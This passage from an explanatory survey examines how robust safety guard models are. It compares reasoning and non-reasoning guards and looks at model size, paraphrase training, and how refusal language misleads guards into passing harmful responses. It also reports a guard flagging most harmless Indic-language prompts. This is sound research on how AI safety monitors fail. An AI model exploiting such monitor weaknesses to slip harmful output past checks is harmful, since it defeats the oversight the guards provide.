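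Component suppression held up best. It lowered the average failure rate on the two other datasets from 20.4% to 4.1% and from 17.0% to 4.0%. In the 17-language test, the smaller HaloGuard scored 86.1 and the larger one 88.0, close to the 87.1 of an earlier multilingual guard.

After paraphrase training, flips in the new styles became rarer in all six guards for responses they had first scored as confidently unsafe. For responses first scored as confidently safe, flips became rarer in three guards and more common in the other three.

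None of these tests added a "not" to a guard's input, changed nothing else and checked whether the verdict changed when it should.

### Does a guard need to reason?

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a label, which ought to help with a sentence like "I'm not saying you shouldn't." Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether it does by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning before the labels had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the version trained to give only the labels scored 81.42.

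Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the text once and gives a label. It scored 82.90, while two published reasoning guards with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 82.05 and 82.50. LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation. When Na had a reasoning guard generate its reasoning from scratch several times, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, so most verdicts were probably determined before the guard generated any reasoning.

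This shows that written reasoning added little on these benchmarks, but Na acknowledges that they may be too easy to show a benefit. Labeling errors could also hide one. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors and judged that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. The true share may well be lower, because they were applying their own policy to their own product. But if even a quarter of the apparent errors are correct verdicts, a guard that understood every prompt would score little higher for it, and differences of a point or less between guards mean almost nothing.

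Na's result also concerns only small guards that learned to imitate written reasoning, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps a large general model. The reasoning variant of Grok was more consistent about "should" and "should not", and the prompt that worked best for counterspeech included step-by-step thinking. But reasoning doesn't reliably remove a shortcut. After Feng and colleagues' repair, refusal language still misled the two reasoning guards on 8.5% and 11.7% of harmful responses, compared with at most 2.9% for each of the other five guards.

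### Does size help?

Larger models in the same family usually do better. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 repeated its original answer in 61% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. On one set of reasoning problems, however, the 12-billion-parameter model repeated its original answer more often than the smallest one. In the three guard families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, refusal language misled the larger guard less often, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average.

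Model size is a poor predictor of this weakness across families. Qwen3.5-9B repeated itself less often than the larger Gemma 3-12B. Barreto and Jana found that even within a family, accuracy on negation was more closely related to a model's attention to negating words than to its size.

Suitable training can outweigh a large difference in size. RoBERTa-large, which has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.2-3B, answered correctly for every version of a passage about 34% of the time after Rezaei and Blanco's exercises and training on CondaQA. Llama, without such training, did so 14.8% of the time. Conversely, the larger HaloGuard model still flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, despite having five times as many parameters as the smaller one and learning from the same data.
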